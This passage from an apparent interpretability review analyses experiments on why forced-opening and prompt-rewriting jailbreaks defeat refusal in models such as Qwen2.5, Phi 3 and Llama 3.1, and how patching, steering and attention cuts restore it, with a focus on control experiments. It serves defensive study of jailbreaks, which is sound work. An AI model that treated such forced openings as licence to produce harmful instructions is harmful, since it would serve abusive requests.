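| How do I install a hidden camera in my tenant's flat? | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| How do I secretly read a colleague's letters? | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| How do I remove a hidden camera from my flat? | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| How do I bake a sponge cake? | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

All three explanations predict a refusal when the donor is the plain version of the jailbroken request, so this donor, though the obvious choice, can't distinguish them. The request about letters is harmful but doesn't mention a camera, so using it as the donor separates the effect of harm from that of the particular words. Patching from the cake question tests for disruption.

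Some controls don't need another donor prompt. Using a random vector of the same norm tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect, and making the original change at another position tests whether the position matters. Repeating the experiment on a base model tests whether the effect depends on safety training.

### A benign donor that also restored refusal

Kwon used most of these controls to study a jailbreak that forces the model's reply to open with agreement. The jailbreak lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. Kwon intervened in the reply because the forced opening comes after the prompt, so it can't change activations on the prompt or a harm score measured there.

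Kwon first replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average activation from the end of harmful prompts. This restored refusal to 97–100% at each of the four layers tested. But the average activation from benign prompts restored refusal just as well, both in Qwen and in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi 3 mini. The benign activation comes from a point where the model is normally about to help, so it's hard to see how its content could have caused a refusal. Kwon concludes that any such replacement breaks the forced continuation, and the model then goes back to refusing.

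The model can still read the harmful request in the prompt, which probably explains why the disruption ends in a refusal. Making the same replacement in replies to benign prompts would test this. The experiment also can't rule out that the harmful donor has an additional effect, since the refusal rate could go no higher with either donor. A weaker intervention could reveal a difference between the donors.

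Disruption can also make a model seem to stop refusing. When Kwon switched off the first attention layer, the refusal phrases disappeared, but the output was meaningless text. Counting only refusal phrases would have misclassified this as compliance. Switching off any single one of the model's 336 attention heads (the parallel units within attention layers) didn't reduce refusal. Kwon checked that switching off heads changed the model's predictions, because a programming error that left the model untouched would also have left refusal unchanged.

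### Random vectors of equal length

Kwon then added only the harm direction at the reply positions and compared its effect with that of 24 random vectors of the same length, each orthogonal to the harm direction. The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts, with 95% intervals for the difference.

| Layer | Harm direction | Random vectors, average | Random vectors, range | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
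| 12 | 48% | 14% | 0 to 60% | 34 points (22 to 46) |
| 8 | 33% | 16% | 0 to 60% | 17 points (6 to 28) |

The model refused 12% of benign prompts when the harm direction was added at layer 12, and none when it was added at layer 8. Kwon also repeated the layer 12 experiment with a direction computed from one set of prompts and tested on another. That direction restored 42% of refusals, compared with 13% for random vectors, so the result doesn't depend on reusing the same prompts.

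The intervals show that the harm direction did better than the average random vector, but not that it is exceptional. Kwon reports results for 23 random vectors at layer 8, and four of them restored more refusals than the harm direction did (35, 37, 53 and 60%). About one random vector in six would therefore do better there, so the result is weak evidence that this particular direction matters at that layer. At layer 12, at least one random vector also did better.

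Random vectors are a fairly easy baseline for a steering vector to beat, because they mostly miss the few directions along which activations vary most. A harder baseline would be the difference in mean activations between two groups of harmless prompts, such as prompts about cooking and prompts about travel, scaled to the same length as the steering vector.

Kwon's harm direction comes from a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, so its effect could come from AdvBench's phrasing even if it restored more refusals than every random vector. Random vectors can't separate harm from phrasing because they have no systematic relation to either. A better control for wording would be a direction computed by comparing Alpaca prompts with harmless prompts that keep AdvBench's phrasing. If this direction restored as many refusals as the harm direction, phrasing would be enough to explain the result.

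### The same push at other positions

Kwon also varied where the harm direction was added within a 22-position window, which covered the forced opening and the next 18 tokens.

| Where the direction was added | Strength | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| All positions | 0.5 | 0% |
| Every other position | 1 | 1% |
| Every other position | 2 | 48% |

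Steering the first half of the positions at strength 1 gave a refusal rate of 42%, while steering all positions at strength 0.5 gave 0%, even though the total amount added was the same. The total therefore can't explain the results. Steering has to be strong enough at each position and applied early.

Kwon corrected the first version of this experiment. In that version, the direction was added to the forced opening when all positions were included, but not when half of them were, so the conditions differed in more than timing. In a later check, adding the direction only to the generated tokens restored at most 3% of refusals, while adding it to the forced opening and the early generated tokens restored 57%.

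Where the direction is added also affects refusal of benign prompts. Adding it to the prompt as well as the reply raised refusal of harmful prompts from 48% to 58%, but it also raised refusal of benign prompts from 12% to 40%. Kwon attributes the increase in benign refusals to the model registering the prompt itself as harmful once the direction is added to it.

### Transferring the model's own refusing state

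The harm direction is only one direction in the activation. In another experiment, Kwon used the whole difference between a run in which the model refuses and one in which it complies. For 260 harmful prompts, Kwon averaged the activations over the early part of the reply, once without the forced opening and once with it, and subtracted:

d = (average without the forced opening) − (average with it)

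Kwon then added d to the early part of jailbroken replies to 100 other prompts. Refusal rose from about 0% to 74%, while a random vector of the same length restored no refusals. Results were similar in Phi 3 mini, at 69% against 2%. Adding d throughout the reply worked only slightly better than adding it to the first half.

The random vectors in this experiment had no effect, while those in the harm direction experiment restored 14% of refusals on average. The two experiments used different positions and vector lengths, so each needed its own random control.

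The difference d is also confounded. The model was writing a refusal in one run and an agreeable answer in the other, so d includes whatever represents the words of a refusal. Adding it might make the model write those words regardless of the request. Kwon tested this by adding the same vector to replies to benign prompts with the forced opening. Refusal rose only from 12% to 18% on these prompts, but to 75% on harmful prompts in the same run. The vector's effect therefore depends on something in the prompt, which could be harm or the wording that accompanies it.

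Matched benign substitutes would make this test stricter. A test of general ability can't replace them, because in the *PatchBench* steering experiments, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, could stay almost unchanged while the model refused many more of the benign prompts that resembled harmful ones.

### A harmless opening with an even lower harm score

Kwon also measured the harm score at the start of the reply and found that it fell from 2.80 without the jailbreak to 0.22 with the forced opening. One could easily take this drop as evidence that the jailbreak suppresses the model's harm signal.

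Kwon then forced harmless openings on the same harmful prompts. An opening that introduced a fun fact lowered the score to −0.82, and one that agreed to write a poem lowered it to −0.11. Both scores were lower than the jailbreak's. The score therefore depends heavily on the text at the measured position, and one should expect a low value after almost any forced opening.

The control doesn't prove that the harm signal remains intact at that position. The model rarely refused after the harmless openings either (0 to 7% of the time), so low scores and low refusal still occurred together. To separate them, a researcher would need an opening that lowers the score without stopping the refusal, or the reverse.

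The poem opening produced no harmful instructions, whereas the jailbreak's opening produced them in 47% of replies. An agreeable phrase is therefore not enough to make the model answer the harmful request, and the opening also has to lead into that answer.

### How a base model changed the explanation

The forced opening could affect the rest of the reply because the model keeps attending to it. At each step, an attention head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one. For the first nine steps after the opening, Kwon set the weights on the opening to zero and rescaled the others.

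Cutting attention to any tokens might disrupt a reply, so Kwon needed a comparison that cut the same amount. The opening received only about 8% of the attention on average, while some tokens at the start of the prompt or in the template received far more. For the comparison, Kwon therefore cut attention to other tokens in each prompt that together received almost exactly as much as the opening.

The table gives the results for the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B. "Harmful content" is the share of replies in which an automatic rule found harmful instructions.

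| Attention removed | Chat model, refusal | Chat model, harmful content | Base model, harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% | 64% |
| To the opening, early in the reply | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| To other tokens, equal amount | 1% | 50% | 64% |
| To the opening, late in the reply | 4% | 53% | 61% |

When the models stopped attending to the opening, harmful content fell by 39 points in the base model and 33 in the chat model. The base model has no safety training, and so no safety mechanism for the opening to hold back. The drop in the chat model therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the opening suppresses such a mechanism. Kwon found the same pattern in a base model with 7 billion parameters, where harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control.

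Kwon therefore attributed the effect to ordinary text continuation rather than defeated safety. Language models generally continue text in the direction it has already taken, and the forced opening sets that direction. When the model can no longer attend to the opening, the base model no longer keeps to that direction, and the chat model sometimes refuses instead. Kwon also found, consistent with this account, that adding the harm direction restored 86% of refusals after a very short opening but only 6 to 12% after a long one that committed the model to detailed instructions.

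The similar drops don't prove that safety training adds nothing. Kwon looked for a difference in the models' predictions by measuring

(rise in the probability of refusal words) / (fall in the probability of continuing to comply)

The rise in the probability of refusal words, divided by the fall in the probability of complying, was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, which Kwon takes as a small safety-specific effect. The eightfold difference is partly due to the denominators, since the probability of complying fell by 5.6 points in the chat model and 17 in the base model. The probability of refusal words therefore rose by about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, a ratio of less than three.

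Kwon next tested whether the effect also passes through the MLPs, the small neural networks that follow each attention step. Adding the difference between the MLP outputs of refusing and complying runs restored 47% of refusals in the chat model. This shows that adding the difference can produce refusals, but not that the model normally uses this route.

For a cleaner test, Kwon calculated the inputs the early MLPs would have received if attention to the opening had been cut, then substituted only those inputs in an otherwise normal run. The probability of complying fell by 21 points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 points in the controls. The probability of refusal words in the chat model rose by only 0.26 points. So the early MLPs help sustain the harmful continuation in both models, but they don't explain the chat model's extra tendency to refuse.

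Cutting attention to the opening also didn't restore refusals in a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The model refused 24% of harmful prompts with the forced opening and 20% after the cut. Harmful content fell from 16% to 0% after the cut, while it was 23% in the control. Cutting attention therefore seems to prevent harmful continuations more generally than it restores refusals.

### Aligning prompts of unequal length

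Patching is more complicated when a jailbreak rewrites the prompt, because the plain request and the jailbreak have different numbers of tokens. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) proposes a method for such cases, LOCA. Given a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, LOCA looks for a few small changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak version too.

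LOCA first matches each jailbreak token with a donor token from the plain request. It pairs the template markers one to one. For the rest of the prompt, it repeats or skips tokens in the plain request to match the jailbreak's length. If the request has 12 tokens and the jailbreak has 60, LOCA pairs each request token with five neighbouring jailbreak tokens. The paired tokens need not be related in meaning.

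LOCA then patches one token along one sparse autoencoder feature at a time. If v is the feature's direction with length one, the patched activation is

h′ = h_jailbreak + v (v · (h_plain − h_jailbreak))

so only the part along v changes. To choose the token and feature, LOCA estimates how much each possible patch would move the model's prediction for the first output token towards its prediction for the plain request. The estimate multiplies the sensitivity of the prediction to a change along v by the size of that change. LOCA applies the best patch, recalculates the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

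In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored the first token of the refusal after an average of six to eight patches in early layers. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison often failed even after 20 patches. The first token is an imperfect measure because a jailbroken reply can begin with the same word as a refusal, which happened in 10% of Llama's cases. Kumar and Ahuja therefore used a classifier to judge full replies to 50 prompts, and LOCA again did better than the other methods.

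Kumar and Ahuja also use the chosen tokens and features to explain individual jailbreaks. In one example, LOCA patched a token in an instruction telling the model to fabricate missing information. They take this as evidence that the model considered such fabrication harmless, although the feature LOCA changed responds to generic text with no clear pattern.

An alignment control weakens this kind of interpretation. Kumar and Ahuja randomly paired tokens from the plain request with tokens from the jailbreak, matching only the template markers, and LOCA worked about as well in Llama as it did with aligned tokens. They find this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens in the harmful request share some general safety information, so any of them can serve as a donor.

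If that is right, an explanation can't depend on which word in the plain request supplied the activation. It could still depend on which jailbreak token received the patch, because the random pairing changed the source of each activation but still let the search choose its destination. Testing whether the destination matters would require applying the same changes to randomly chosen jailbreak tokens.

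The size of the search might also explain the result. In the printed example, LOCA could choose among hundreds of tokens and more than 125,000 features, which may be enough to find patches that produce the first word of a refusal whatever the donor contains. One of the patches in the example even strengthened a feature that responds to generally harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja could check this by running the same search, still aiming for the refusal, with activations from a matched benign donor. If about six patches were again enough, the donor's harmful content could not explain the success.

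Patches on the template markers need a separate test because those positions contain information about the refusal itself. LOCA selected them more often in Llama's middle layers than in its early layers. Copying an activation from these positions may transfer the decision to refuse without showing what in the prompt led to it. Restricting the search to the tokens of the request would avoid this.

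### A donor with the same rule but different words

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies abstract rules rather than refusal, and uses a donor that shares no words with the target prompt. A prompt shows patterns of three unrelated words, such as "cup lamp cup", and the model has to complete a new one. In this example, the third word repeats the first, so the model should continue "tree sock" with "tree".

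Models often fail to apply a rule after one example but succeed after ten. To test whether certain attention heads represent the rule, Wessel copied their outputs from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt. In the ordinary version, the two prompts shared words, so the patch could have carried information about particular words as well as the rule. In the control, the ten-example prompt followed the same rule but used entirely different words from the one-example prompt.

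| Model | Accuracy without patch | Donor with shared words | Donor with different words | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 52% |

The last column divides the gain from the donor with different words by the gain from the donor with shared words. In Llama, the patch seems to transfer the rule and nothing about the words. In the other two models, between a third and a half of the gain depends on the words. Patching randomly chosen heads changed accuracy on this rule by at most 7.5 points in any model.

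A refusal study could calculate the same share using two harmful requests as donors. Both would have the same structure and number of tokens, but only one would contain the target's content words. Changing only the words would avoid the problem with Wang's donors, which also differed in context. If patching from the donor with different words keeps the whole effect, the effect doesn't depend on the target's content words. The patch could still carry the request's structure, so the study would also need a benign donor with that structure.

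### Comparing refusal words with other words

The way researchers measure an intervention or a model component can also introduce confounds. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a model push it towards refusal words. They converted the activations before and after each attention step and MLP into scores for every word in the vocabulary, then calculated how much each one raised the scores of refusal words relative to those of compliance words. They subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and compared 18 base models with their chat versions.

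In the chat models, the MLPs pushed towards refusal words more strongly than attention did. But a component that makes large changes to the scores of many words would also make large changes to the scores of refusal words. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies and divided the push towards refusal words by the median push towards the control words. A ratio near 1 means that the component pushes towards refusal words about as strongly as it pushes towards the control words.

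The ratio rose from 1.10 in the base models to 4.20 in the chat models for the MLPs, and from 0.77 to 1.63 for attention. Both ratios increased in all 18 pairs, so chat training makes the push more specific to refusal, particularly in the MLPs.

Weng and colleagues measured base models without the chat template and at a different position, which could also have affected the comparison. They repeated it with identical inputs and positions for six pairs of base and chat models, and the MLPs' push towards refusal words was again stronger in every chat model. But the control vocabularies test only whether the effect on the output is specific to refusal words. Finding out whether the MLPs respond to the prompts' harmfulness or to their wording would require matched benign substitutes.

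Weng and colleagues also patched early attention steps, which shifted the model's tendency to refuse. Restoring the later MLPs to their original outputs removed much of this shift. As a control, they restored later attention steps instead, which removed substantially less of it. This makes it less likely that restoring just any later component would have had the same effect.

### Controls and rival explanations

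The first eight rows of the table summarise the controls in Kwon's experiments on the forced opening. The last three come from the studies by Kumar and Ahuja, by Wessel, and by Weng and colleagues.

| Control | Rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign donor | Replacing the activation disrupts the reply, whatever the donor contains | Harmful and benign donors both restored 97 to 100% of refusals |
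| Random vectors against the harm direction | Any push of that length restores refusal | 48% for the harm direction and 14% for the average random vector, though some random vectors did better |
| Random vector against the refusing state | Any push of that length restores refusal | 74% for the refusing state and 0% for the random vector |
| Refusing state added to replies to benign prompts | The vector forces refusal phrases regardless of the request | Benign refusals rose from 12% to 18%, while harmful refusals reached 75% |
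| Another position | Only the total amount added matters | 42% in the first half of the window and 6% in the second half at double strength |
| Harmless forced opening | The harm score reflects the text at the measured position | −0.82, lower than the jailbreak's 0.22 |
| Equal attention removed from other tokens | Any loss of attention restores refusal | 24% after cutting attention to the opening and 1% in the control |
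| Base model | The effect doesn't depend on safety training | Harmful content also fell in the base model, from 64% to 25% |
| Random token alignment | The source token of each patch doesn't matter | Random alignment worked about as well in Llama |
| Donor with different words | The patch carries particular words | The donor kept 100% of the gain in Llama, 69% in Gemma and 52% in Qwen |
| Matched control vocabularies | The component pushes strongly towards many words | The MLPs' ratio for refusal words rose from 1.10 to 4.20 with chat training |
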